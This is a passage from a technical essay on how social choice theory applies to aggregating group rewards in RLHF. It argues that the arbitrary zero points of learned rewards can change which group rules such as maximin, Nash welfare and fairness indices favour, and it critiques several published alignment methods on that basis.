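Sen considered scores for which each person has their own arbitrary zero and unit. These scores contain more than a ranking, since they show whether a person's gain from C to B is larger than their gain from B to A. Arrow's result still applies to them. In Blackorby and Bossert's version, a rule must be a dictatorship if it is continuous (tiny changes in scores don't cause jumps in the ranking) and ranks A above B whenever everyone is better off under A. The extra information is lost because comparing two responses involves only two scores per person, and a shift and a rescaling can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order.

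A short argument with two groups shows why no rule for combining such scores is fair. Under the anonymity axiom, only the scores matter, not who has them, so (5, 1) and (1, 5) are equally good.

1. Start with A = (5, 1) and B = (3, 2). Halve group 1's scores and subtract 0.5, which turns 5 and 3 into 2 and 1. Double group 2's scores and add 1, which turns 1 and 2 into 3 and 5.
2. A is now (2, 3) and B is (1, 5). These changes carried no information, so the ranking is the same as before.
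3. By anonymity, (2, 3) is as good as (3, 2), which was B's original list, and (1, 5) is as good as (5, 1), which was A's.
4. A is therefore at least as good as B exactly when B is at least as good as A, so the two must tie. The same goes for any two lists on which the groups disagree.
5. Now consider (6, 1.5). The groups disagree about it and B, so it ties with B, and hence with A. But both groups are better off under (6, 1.5) than under A, so it can't tie with A.

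Allowing comparisons of gains between people removes the contradiction. Suppose people share a unit but each has their own zero, so the permitted changes are a separate shift for each person and a common rescaling. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the sum is then the only rule satisfying anonymity, strong Pareto and Arrow's condition about irrelevant options. Strong Pareto means that an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

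We first prove that two lists with the same total must tie. For example, anonymity lets us sort (5, 1) and (4, 2) into (1, 5) and (2, 4). Invariance to separate shifts lets us subtract the smaller number in each position, here 1 and 4, from both lists, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). Sorting again gives (0, 1) twice, so the original lists tie. With more people, repeating these steps always reduces both lists to zeros. If the totals differ, as with A's 6 and B's 5, we can lower group 1's score under A to 4, which gives (4, 1), a list that ties with B. A is better than (4, 1) by strong Pareto, so A is better than B.

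This argument doesn't rescale the scores, so it holds even if everyone's unit is fixed. With free zeros and the other axioms, the sum is the only possible rule. Roberts adds that without anonymity, the possible rules are weighted sums, in which some people's gains may count for more than others'.

If only the levels of people's scores can be compared, the permitted changes include any increasing transformation applied to everyone's scores alike. Suppose a change raises the worse-off of two people from 1 to 2 and lowers the better-off from 6 to 5. One transformation turns 1, 2, 5 and 6 into 1, 2, 5 and 1,000, which makes the loss much larger than the gain. Another turns them into 1, 900, 901 and 902, which makes the loss much smaller than the gain. The sizes of the gain and loss therefore can't affect the decision, so the rule must favor the worse-off person in every conflict of this kind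 or the better-off person in every one. It can't treat all these conflicts as ties, because a slightly larger gain for the worse-off person would then also produce a tie, which violates strong Pareto.

d'Aspremont and Gevers use this reasoning to derive leximin. Besides anonymity, strong Pareto and the condition about irrelevant options, they assume separability, meaning that people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. They also exclude leximax, the mirror image of leximin that favours the best-off. With continuity in place of separability, and a weaker Pareto axiom, Blackorby and Bossert report that the options are rules that look at one position only: the lowest score, the highest, or some fixed rank in between. Maximin is the first of these.

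Surprisingly few kinds of rule survive when both levels and gains can be compared across people, so that only a common shift and a common rescaling are free. For three or more people, anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and continuity again single out the sum. Replacing continuity with a minimal concern for equity leaves leximin and rules that agree with the sum whenever totals differ. These free changes prevent a rule from tolerating small inequalities while becoming stricter about large ones. In Roberts's example, if (10, 10) is exactly as good as (8, 14), it must also be exactly as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18), which halve and double the distances from 10.

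To get rules between the sum and leximin, something more must be fixed. Blackorby and Bossert keep the axioms of anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and continuity, again for at least three people, and change only what is free:

- If the unit is fixed and only a common shift is free, the possible rules are the Kolm-Pollak family, including the sum.
- If zero is fixed and only a common rescaling is free, the possible rules are the "global means". Each non-negative score u contributes u^r to the total, and each negative score contributes −β(−u)^r, where r and β are positive constants.

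With r = 1/2 and β = 1, global means favour equality among positive scores but inequality among negative ones. The scores (−1, −1) get −2, while (0, −2) gets −1.41 and so ranks higher. The square root is therefore a sensible way of favouring the worse-off only if the scores have an absolute zero and are all above it. Learned rewards often aren't above zero. In the direct method of training on comparisons, for example, group 2's reward for response A was −1.31.

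### Changes in welfare and changes in units

These theorems assume that any permitted change in the numbers only changes how well-being is described. But the numbers would also change if people's lives got better or worse. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that the standard method can't represent the difference between a change in description and a change in well-being, a problem Sen had pointed out in 1977.

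Their example has two people and two options, X and Y. The rule compares totals if everyone reaches a minimum acceptable level under both options, and otherwise uses maximin. The scores could be life expectancies, measured first in years and then in half-years, with the minimum at 25 years.

| Situation | X | Y | Minimum | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | X, by 110 to 100 |
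| Everyone's welfare halves | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | Y, by 25 to 20 |
| The same welfare in half-size units | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | Y, by 50 to 40 |

People really become worse off between the first and second rows, and it seems reasonable to start giving priority to the worst-off person. Only the unit changes between the second and third rows, so Y should remain better. But the third row has exactly the same scores as the first, and a rule that uses only the scores must rank X and Y the same way in both. The standard method therefore excludes this shift in priority, however reasonable it is.

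Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to attach a description of the scale to every set of scores. The ranking must then stay the same under a change of unit only if the description, and with it the threshold, changes too. This weakens the theorems considerably, and even Arrow's conclusion no longer follows. One can choose any ranking that satisfies the other axioms on one scale, and invariance only requires the same ranking when the scores are converted to other scales.

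*Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) goes further and applies its rules directly to how well off people are, without representing welfare by numbers. We can talk about an object's mass in the same way, without choosing between grams and ounces. Under this approach, doubling everyone's welfare is always a real change, so the arbitrary choice of unit is no reason to ignore it.

In this framework, a rule can refer to a special level of welfare without requiring a more informative scale. One of Nebel's examples first counts the people above a certain level and uses leximin to break ties. It needs only comparisons of who is better off than whom, just as a rock collector can insist on minerals above a certain Mohs hardness while treating the Mohs scale as only a ranking. Kolm-Pollak rules work similarly if we replace γ with a fixed amount of welfare and measure everyone's welfare as a multiple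 of it. Dividing all scores by 4 changed the Kolm-Pollak ranking earlier because γ stayed at 1. If the division had only changed the unit, γ should have become 4, and B would still have won.

Nebel also questions the theorem that leads to the sum. If levels of welfare can't be compared between people, it makes no sense to swap one person's level with another's, as anonymity requires. One can swap gains and losses instead. But the principle that gains and losses count equally whoever has them, together with strong Pareto, already implies the sum without invariance. That principle is also very close to the conclusion it is meant to support.

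One could restore the old requirements by adopting the general principle that two situations must receive the same ranking if they differ only by a change that preserves all the relations between levels of welfare. Nebel considers the argument for this principle that we may be able to judge how well off someone is only by comparison with other people and other outcomes, so we could never detect that everyone was better off by the same amount. Nebel replies that the correct ranking need not always be knowable, and that our judgements about which outcomes are better might themselves be evidence about levels. However, Nebel concedes that a theory without special levels is simpler, other things being equal.

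I find no reply to this that would make invariance compulsory for theories of welfare.

We can show that a rule may refer to a special level of welfare without knowing where that level is. Labelling that level zero also doesn't make ratios of welfare meaningful. Celsius puts zero at water's freezing point, which is physically special, but as Nebel points out, that doesn't make Celsius a ratio scale of temperature.

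### When the change really is only in the description

The free constant in a learned reward is part of the description of people's preferences, so changing it for group 2 makes nobody better or worse off. The objection about real changes in welfare therefore gives a developer no reason to let that change decide which response people receive. Here, invariance to separate shifts is a test of evidence, because a conclusion that changes under such shifts doesn't follow from the annotators' choices.

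Roberts distinguishes meaningless information from information that is merely unavailable, and a reward's zero could well be merely unavailable. There may be a level of welfare below which no group should fall, but the developer would have to work out which fitted score corresponds to it. Morreau and Weymark could move their threshold from 25 to 50 because they knew the unit had halved. If retraining adds 3 to group 2's scores, that group's threshold should likewise move from 2 to 5, but the developer can't tell from the choices that the scores have shifted.

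Of the seven rules, only the sum survives a change of zero, even when the constant added differs from prompt to prompt. But the sum requires a common unit. If group 1's scores are further apart only because its members choose more carefully, then each group's scale is arbitrary too, and Sen's impossibility result applies again.

One way out is to let a third option influence the ranking of A and B. The Borda count, a voting method, gives a response one point each time a group ranks another response below it. In the example, A, B and C get 2 points each and tie. d'Aspremont and Gevers also describe a version of the Nash product that multiplies gains over a status quo. If a refusal to answer is the status quo and scores (0, 0), the products are 5 for A and 6 for B. Adding 3 to group 2's scores also adds 3 to its score for the refusal, so the gains don't change. But the ranking depends on the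 choice of status quo. If the refusal scored (0, −2), A would win 15 to 12. The method also doesn't rank responses that are worse than the status quo for at least one group. Rescaling each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 also lets other options influence the ranking.

The other option is to accept an incomplete ranking. Roberts describes a cautious approach that ranks two options only if every set of scores compatible with the information ranks them the same way. With no information about the groups' relative zeros, maximin can then rank only pairs on which the groups agree. When two groups disagree, lowering either group's scores far enough makes that group the worst-off under both responses, so maximin follows its preference.

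Rough information would settle more cases. Moving from A to B lowers group 1's score by two points and raises group 2's by one, so the sum favours A unless a point for group 2 is worth more than two points for group 1. Maximin favours B as long as the correct zero would raise group 2's scores, relative to group 1's, by less than 2. A developer could use maximin here without knowing the exact zero, but would need evidence that the correction is below 2. Comparisons between responses don't provide that evidence.

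## Maximin and the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF for annotators who disagree. The method applies maximin directly to learned rewards by training one policy for everybody and, at each step, trying to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. Maximin requires reward levels that are comparable between groups, but the method takes these levels from reward models whose training did not set a zero point.

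### How a shift changes whom training helps

The method first sorts annotators into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm then assigns each annotator to the model that gives the highest joint probability to that annotator's choices, refits each model to its annotators' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to one model's scores can't move an annotator between groups.

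The constant matters in the next stage. Write F_u(π) for group u's expected reward under the policy π, averaged over prompts and responses. MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

(lowest F_u(π) among the groups) − β × (divergence from the reference policy).

Adding c_u to all of group u's rewards changes F_u(π) to F_u(π) + c_u. This wouldn't matter with only one group, but with several, c_u affects which group is lowest. The KL penalty can't correct for this because it is the same whichever group is lowest.

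The training algorithm computes F_u for every group, picks the group with the lowest value, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. Suppose that in the two-group example the policy starts by choosing A, B and C equally often. Group 1 then averages 3 and group 2 averages 2, so the first update raises group 2's reward by making C more likely. Adding 3 points to all of group 2's scores doesn't change its preferences, but it raises the group's average to 5, so the first update raises group 1's reward instead by making A more likely.

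If the policy must settle on a single response, the lowest scores are as follows.

| Change to the scores | A | B | C | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Add 3 to group 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Subtract 3 from group 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | C |
| Add 3 to both groups | 4 | 5 | 4 | B |

Adding the same constant to every group's scores doesn't change which response wins, but adding different constants can make any of the three responses win. B wins only if the constant added to group 2's scores is between −1 and 2.

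Real policies can also randomise, which makes them sensitive to even small shifts. Without the KL penalty, a policy can choose A with probability p and C otherwise. B can be ignored because it gives each group the same expected score as an even mixture of A and C. Group 1 expects 1 + 4p, and group 2 expects 3 − 2p plus any constant c. Maximin makes these equal where possible, so p = (2 + c)/6. On the original scores, p is one third and both groups expect 2.33. With c = 3, p rises to five sixths, so group 1 expects 4.33 and group 2 expects 1.33 on its original scale. As c goes from −2 to 4, p goes from 0 to 1, so every possible compromise between the groups is the maximin solution for some constant.

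Chakraborty and colleagues measure how badly a single reward model serves a group by its "alignment gap", which is the value to the group of its own best policy minus the value to it of the policy it gets, with the KL penalty subtracted from both. They prove a lower bound on this gap that is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences. Any constant added to a group's reward appears in both values and cancels, so shifting different groups' rewards by different amounts doesn't change the gap. Such shifts can, however, change which policy their proposed maximin objective selects.

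### What the experiments measured

In their film-review experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-2 and simulated both groups' preferences. A sentiment classifier determined the preferences of the majority group, which supplied 80 per cent of the data. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and concise.

A larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Each of three datasets combined two groups of 30 simulated users with opposite instructions, such as to prefer answers that a primary-school pupil could follow or answers that only a specialist could. The clustering put every user in the right group after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with the original model's answers, judging by each group's instructions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model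 won. The last two columns are for models trained on a single reward, with the first group in each pair either the same size as the second or ten times as large.

| Group's preference | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Specialist | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Informative | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
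| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF learned from an evenly split pool of users, so the 1:1 column is the fairest comparison. MaxMin-RLHF is ahead in all six rows, but usually by 3 points or less, and a win rate over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. The baselines also all used a single reward model. Training a policy on the sum of the two group rewards would have shown whether the improvement came from maximin or just from modelling the groups separately, and it doesn't require setting a zero point for either reward.

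Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) point out in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward to that group's data alone, which makes the estimate poor for a small minority. Their method instead uses everyone's choices to learn a few traits, scores each response on them, and gives each group its own weights on those traits. As in MaxMin-RLHF, the policy then maximises the lowest group reward, but with an extra penalty for uncertainty.

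They tested both methods with simulated groups whose true preferences followed known "gold" scores. For film reviews, the majority wanted concise text, while the minority's gold score weighted positive sentiment at 70 per cent and conciseness at 30 per cent. When the minority supplied 1 per cent of the data, its average gold score was 0.590 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.687 under the new method. At 20 per cent, the scores were 0.673 and 0.725. A policy trained by maximin on the gold scores reached 0.808.

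Results on school mathematics problems were more mixed. Both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanation. With a 5 per cent minority, the new method raised the minority's score from 0.137 to 0.288. It also raised the share of problems on which the minority's score beat that of the gold-trained policy, from 5 to 25 per cent. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher for the minority than the new method did when the minority was 15 per cent (0.317 against 0.277) or 20 per cent (0.296 against 0.270).

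MaxMin-RLHF's results in this task are odd for a method meant to help the worst-off group. With a 5 per cent minority, the minority scored 0.137 and the majority 0.687, but with a 1 per cent minority the scores were 0.239 and 0.405. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate reward estimates from too little data. Accidental constants in the learned rewards could also have contributed, because a minority reward model that scored everything highly would have made the majority look worst-off and directed the updates to it. The paper reports neither the levels of the learned rewards nor which group the algorithm selected, so its results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

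Neither paper describes normalising the learned rewards before taking the minimum. Mukherjee and colleagues normalise some components of the gold scores, such as length. But the reward models are trained only on which response in each pair has the higher gold score, so this normalisation does not give the learned rewards a common zero.

Sharing traits across groups doesn't supply a zero point either. Suppose that group 1 puts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two traits and group 2 puts weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on them. Adding 3 to every response's score on the second trait changes no comparison between responses, but it raises group 1's rewards by 0.9 and group 2's by 2.4. Mukherjee and colleagues mention that earlier work included a fixed vector of such shifts in its formulas, but they omit it for clarity. The omission does little harm when they compare estimates for one group at a time, but the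 vector can change which group has the lowest reward.

### Which results survive a shift

In a third task, on dialogue, the claim about which group is worse off depends on where zero is set. The minority's gold score came from an existing reward model for helpfulness. The majority's was a weighted average, with 30 per cent from helpfulness and 70 per cent from another model's score for harmlessness. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the majority was the "reward minority", meaning the group with the lower reward, because its average scores were negative. With a 1 per cent minority, for example, their method gave averages of −0.329 for the majority and 0.017 for the minority. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score would raise the majority's average to 0.371, above the minority's, without changing which response either group prefers in any pair.

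The two papers' other findings can be sorted by the same test.

| Finding | Can a separate shift change it? |
|---|---|
| Which annotators form a group | No |
| A reward model's accuracy within a group | No |
| A policy's win rate by one group's standards | No |
| The difference between two policies' scores for one group | No |
| The percentage improvement in one group's score | Yes |
| Whether two groups' scores have reached parity | Yes |
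| Which group is the "reward minority" | Yes |
| Which group an update serves | Yes |

In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices but only 42 per cent of the minority's. Moving the zero point would not change the accuracy within either group, but it would change a percentage improvement in reward. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the rise from 0.590 to 0.687 as a 16.5 per cent improvement. If the scale started one point lower, the same rise of 0.097 would be a 6 per cent improvement.

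The win rates are sound measurements of the trained policies. But maximin determined which group the training served, so different constants could have led to different policies with different win rates. The gold-trained policy has the same weakness, because the zero points of the gold scores determined which group it served.

Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how much data is enough to identify the worst-off group. Their proof relies on a lemma that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, which means that the policy spreads its probability most evenly over responses. A group's ideal policy is the best policy for that group alone, given the KL penalty.

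The lemma can't be true for every choice of zero. With β = 1 and a reference policy that treats A, B and C equally, the ideal policy's entropy is 0.44 for group 1 and 0.83 for group 2. Adding a constant to a group's scores changes neither entropy, so group 2 is always the worst-off group according to the lemma. But if we add 5 to group 2's scores, they become 6, 7 and 8, and group 1 is worst off under every policy because it can't score above 5.

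The mistake comes from a missing constant. For a single prompt, a group's expected reward less the KL penalty equals

β × log Z_u − β × (divergence from the group's ideal policy),

where Z_u is the normalising sum in the formula for that policy. Adding c to the group's rewards adds c to the first term. The proof drops this term when it compares groups, which would be legitimate only if the term were the same for all of them. That amounts to choosing a zero for each group. Without such a choice, the estimate of how much data is enough has no support.

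### Worst-case loss, regret and gain

A developer can avoid the free constants by comparing groups on something other than reward. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the policy directly on comparisons to minimise the highest group loss. The loss on each comparison is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, calculated from the rewards that the policy implies. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups that have accumulated more loss. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding a different constant to each group's rewards can't change which group has the highest loss.

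This loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, not how badly its responses serve the group. A model that gives exactly the right probabilities for choices between A and B has an average loss of 0.37 for group 1, whose members agree 88 per cent of the time, and 0.58 for group 2, whose members agree 73 per cent of the time. Group 2 counts as worse off only because its choices are less consistent. A group that didn't care which response it received and chose at random would have a loss of at least 0.69, however good the model, and would keep gaining weight even though training could not help it. Ramesh and colleagues note that groups are usually easier to learn when the responses are further apart in reward.

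Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's identity to the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. This removes most of the conflict between groups that made the zero point matter. If each group can have its own policy, giving every group its best policy makes the lowest reward as high as possible, wherever the zeros are. Ramesh and colleagues use this to show that a maximin objective on rewards leads to the same training loss as their own. A free constant is a problem when groups must share a response, as they do in MaxMin-RLHF, or when they compete for a small model's limited capacity.

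They tested the method on opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the most popular one in that country and the other was a random alternative. Averaged over five runs, a version of the method with a squared loss reduced the highest loss among the countries and raised the lowest accuracy, compared with the same training without group weights. Neither measure depends on where the zero point of the rewards is set. The result is good evidence that the model got better at predicting majority opinions in the worst-predicted country, but it is not evidence about whether people there were better off.

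In simulations with known rewards, Ramesh and colleagues also report a measure closer to welfare. For each group, they subtract the reward of the option that the trained model ranks first from the reward of the group's best option, and they report the largest of these shortfalls. On average over 20 runs, this largest shortfall was smaller with their method than with ordinary training. The shortfall is a form of regret, like the alignment gap. Adding a different constant to each group's rewards doesn't change regret, because regret is the difference between two rewards for the same group. The same is true of a group's gain over the reference policy.

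These measures can nevertheless disagree about what to choose. The table applies them to the example, again with one response for everybody.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst regret | 2 | 2 | 4 | A or B |
| Largest worst gain, reference policy uniform | −1 | 0 | −2 | B |
| Largest worst gain, reference policy picks A 80%, B 10%, C 10% | −0.3 | −1.4 | −3.4 | A |

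Adding 3 to group 2's scores changes none of these numbers. But using regret assumes that all groups are equally well off with their favourite responses, and using gain assumes that they are equally well off under the reference policy. If the reference policy already favours group 1, any move towards group 2 looks like a loss for group 1 under the gain rule. Both measures still require a point of reward to mean the same for each group.

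### Worst-case scores from several reward models

Developers also use the minimum for a purpose unrelated to fairness. They train an ensemble, a set of reward models for the same people, and trust a response only if the lowest score it gets from any model is still high. The models can differ in their zero points as well as in how they rate quality, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues centred their models' scores.

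Suppose one model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. The responses' lowest scores are 0 and 1, so the second response wins. Adding 2 to the second model's scores makes them 2 and 3. The lowest scores are then 2 and 1, so the first response wins. Subtracting the standard deviation of the models' scores from their mean, another common way to penalise disagreement, has the same problem. It gives 0 and 1 before the shift, and 2 and 1 after it. With the plain mean, the responses tie both times. If the constants added to the models' scores differ by much more than the responses' scores do, the minimum always comes from the same model and the other models have no influence.

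Centring suits this problem well because all the models learn from the same annotators' choices and estimate the same reward, so differences between their zeros are arbitrary results of training. When the scores belong to different groups of people, however, one group may really be worse served by every available response, and centring each group's scores would hide that.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time in summarising posts and in a dialogue task. The researchers therefore compared ensembles of five models that differed in pretraining with ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning.

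Ensembles helped, but taking the minimum score, the pessimistic choice, added little. In the summarisation task, summaries chosen using the largest single models beat those of the untuned policy 85.3 per cent of the time, on average. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3 per cent when the models shared their pretraining and to 90 per cent when they didn't. The mean was usually the best way to combine scores, or close to it. The minimum did slightly better on summaries with smaller models but was worse overall. A developer who uses the mean also doesn't need to align the models' zeros.

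No way of combining scores can correct a mistake that all the models share. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists, because all the models rewarded that format. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. As an averaged ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the policy converges on the optimal policy for the models' mean reward. If the models share a bias, the mean reward has it too, so the policy converges on the wrong target.

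## Concave welfare functions and fairness ratios

A developer who wants to favour worse-off groups without ignoring everyone else can use a concave rule between the sum and maximin. A common choice is the isoelastic family. For M groups with scores u₁ to u_M, it gives each option the value

[(u₁^α + … + u_M^α) / M]^(1/α),

where α is at most 1 and not 0. Lower values of α favour the worse-off more strongly. The limit as α approaches 0 is the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, which ranks options in the same order as the Nash product.

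These formulas need positive scores. The product of two negative scores is positive, so (−3, −2) gets 6 and ranks above (−1, −1), which gets 1, although both groups score lower in the first pair. With α = 1/2, the formula takes square roots, and negative scores have no real ones. With α = −1, (1, −0.9) gets −18 and the worse pair (1, −1.1) gets 22. Learned rewards are often negative, so a developer usually has to add a constant to them before using an isoelastic rule.

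### How a constant changes aversion to inequality

The size of that constant affects the choice. The table shows the Nash products in the two-group example after adding the same constant to every score.

| Added to every score | A | B | C | Nash welfare picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 | B |
| 2 | 21 | 20 | 15 | A |
| 10 | 165 | 156 | 143 | A |

With two groups, adding C to both scores turns the product into

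(u₁ + C)(u₂ + C) = C² + C × (u₁ + u₂) + u₁u₂.

The first term is the same for every response. The second is C times the plain sum, and the third is the original product. A's sum is 1 higher than B's and its product is 1 lower, so A wins whenever C is above 1.

The same thing happens with any number of groups. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of logarithms, and when C is large compared with the scores,

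log(u + C) ≈ log C + u/C − u²/(2C²).

Dropping log C and multiplying by C leaves u − u²/(2C) for each group. As C grows, the second term approaches zero and Nash welfare approaches the plain sum. For other members of the family, the expression is u − (1 − α)u²/(2C). Only the ratio of 1 − α to C matters here, so doubling C has about the same effect as halving 1 − α. A developer who chooses α carefully but picks C for convenience therefore sets the aversion to inequality partly by accident.

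### The constant in multi-party training

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, make this constant explicit in the 2026 revision of their paper. They want a single policy for several parties, each of which may be a person or a group of stakeholders. Party m's reward for response y to prompt x is

θ_m · φ(x, y) + C0,

where φ is a list of known features, θ_m is the party's list of weights on them, and C0 is the same for everyone. The weights have length at most B and the features length at most L, so the first part of the reward can't fall below −BL. Setting C0 above BL keeps every party's value positive under every policy. C0 cancels from every comparison, and Zhong and colleagues state that different values of it may lead to different policies.

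Their algorithm estimates all the parties' weights together, assuming they are built from a few shared components. It puts a confidence set around each party's estimate and picks the policy whose Nash welfare is highest when each party's weights take the least favourable values in its set. They prove that the policy's shortfall in Nash welfare shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per party. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in the features, that the parties differ enough to reveal the shared components, and that the comparisons cover the features that matter for the best policy. It considers only policies that don't randomise. They also state that "all guarantees below are conditional on this fixed normalization", meaning C0.

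More data can improve coverage, but it can't help us choose C0. The theorem measures the shortfall from the policy that is best for the chosen C0, so it would hold equally well for another constant and the policy that is best for that one.

One of the guarantees becomes easier to meet as C0 grows. Zhong and colleagues call a policy approximately efficient if no alternative raises one party's value by a given percentage without lowering anyone else's. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and an alternative would raise one party's value from 2 to 3 and harm nobody. That is a 50 per cent improvement, so the policy fails. Raising C0 by 98 makes the party's value 100, so the same gain of 1 is only a 1 per cent improvement and the policy passes.

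In their simulation, 24 parties form three equal clusters, and a policy must choose one of nine responses in each of three equally common situations. They set C0 to 8.5, but any value above about 4.75 would have met their condition. The best policy for other values of C0 follows from the rewards they list, if we ignore small differences within clusters. The last three columns give each cluster's average reward before adding C0.

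| C0 | Whose favourite the best policy chooses in the three situations | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75 to 17.9 | Clusters 1, 2 and 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 17.9 to 37.9 | Clusters 1, 1 and 3 | 2.08 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| Above 37.9 | Cluster 1 every time | 3.33 | −0.42 | −0.58 |

The last policy also maximises the plain sum. With C0 at 8.5, each of the three clusters falls between 2.25 and 2.5 points short of its own best policy. With C0 at 40, cluster 1 would lose nothing and the other two would lose about 3.5 points each. Every simulated annotator would make each choice with the same probability in both cases.

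Zhong and colleagues favour Nash welfare partly because its ranking stays the same when one party's rewards are rescaled, so a party can't dominate just by having larger numbers. But this is guaranteed only if the whole reward is rescaled, including C0. If a group's annotators choose more consistently, only the learned part grows, and the ranking can change. In the two-group example with 2 added to every score, A wins 21 to 20. If we double group 2's learned scores before adding the 2, B wins 30 to 28.

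### Where the Nash product gets its zero

The Nash product comes from John Nash's work on bargaining in the early 1950s. There, the zero for each bargainer is their disagreement point, the utility they get if the talks fail. Nash's solution is the outcome with the highest product of the bargainers' gains over their disagreement points, among outcomes that everyone prefers to disagreement.

One version of the Nash product multiplies people's gains over a status quo. The option that maximizes it doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of anyone's scores, while changing one person's unit can change which option has the highest sum.

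The first version of Zhong and colleagues' paper used this form. For each prompt, it set each party's zero at that party's lowest reward for any response, and mentioned the reward under a reference policy as an alternative. The table compares disagreement points in the two-group example. The third row adds a response D that scores (1, −6).

| Disagreement point | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
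| A refusal that scores (0, 0) | 5 | 6 | 3 | B |
| Each group's worst of A, B and C | 0 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Each group's worst of A, B, C and D | 28 | 16 | 0 | A |
| The average of A, B and C | – | – | – | None |

With the lowest reward as zero, any response that is some group's least favourite gets a product of zero, however good it is for the other groups. Adding D to the options changes the choice from B to A, although nobody would pick D. This is a problem for language models because they can produce almost any text. Their worst possible response is probably gibberish, which annotators rarely compare with anything, so the reward model's score for it means little. In the last row, the rule selects no response because none of the three is better than the average for both groups.

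The developer has to choose which outcome counts as disagreement between groups of annotators, because the groups aren't negotiating. When a union and an employer negotiate, that outcome is whatever would actually happen without a deal.

### Predicted agreement

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) applied isoelastic rules to real disagreements. Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A version of the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla then drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model used each participant's written opinion to predict a score for how much they would agree with each statement, and a welfare function combined the scores to pick one. Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity"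 that the scores are comparable between people.

Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale with a labelled midpoint, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. But before training the reward model, the researchers turned each participant's six ratings into pairwise comparisons, discarding pairs that were a point or less apart. If one person rates two statements 7 and 5, and another rates them 3 and 1, each contributes the same comparison. The training data doesn't show that the first person agrees with both statements and the second disagrees with both. The model's outputs are therefore ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards, whose zero point is arbitrary, and they must be made positive before they can be used to calculate Nash welfare.

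The main results don't depend on this, because they use the average score to select statements and the participants' own ratings to evaluate them. Selected statements did better than unselected ones from the same model, by both the average and the lowest rating in the group. On 41 per cent of the questions that had divided a group, everyone at least mildly agreed with a selected statement. That finding depends on the midpoint of the rating scale, so the reward model's scores alone could not have supported it.

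In a further experiment, the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to the average or lowest ratings. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements with a high average already take account of minority views. A large positive constant in the scores would also make Nash welfare agree with the average. But it wouldn't make maximin agree with the average, and maximin made no reliable difference either, so a common constant can't be the whole explanation.

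### Fairness ratios

Some researchers measure how equally rewards are distributed instead of combining them into a welfare total. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, a different team from the one behind InstructGPT, treat rewards as a resource to share out, as an engineer might share bandwidth between users. They use a family of indices from research on computer networks. Its best-known member is Jain's index, which for n amounts is

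(sum of the amounts)² / (n × sum of their squares).

The index equals 1 when all the amounts are equal and 1/n when one of n recipients gets everything. Multiplying every amount by the same positive number leaves it unchanged, which is one of the family's defining properties. As the two-group example shows, adding the same number to every amount can change the index.

| Change to the scores | A | B | C |
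|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Multiply all by 10 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Add 3 to both groups | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
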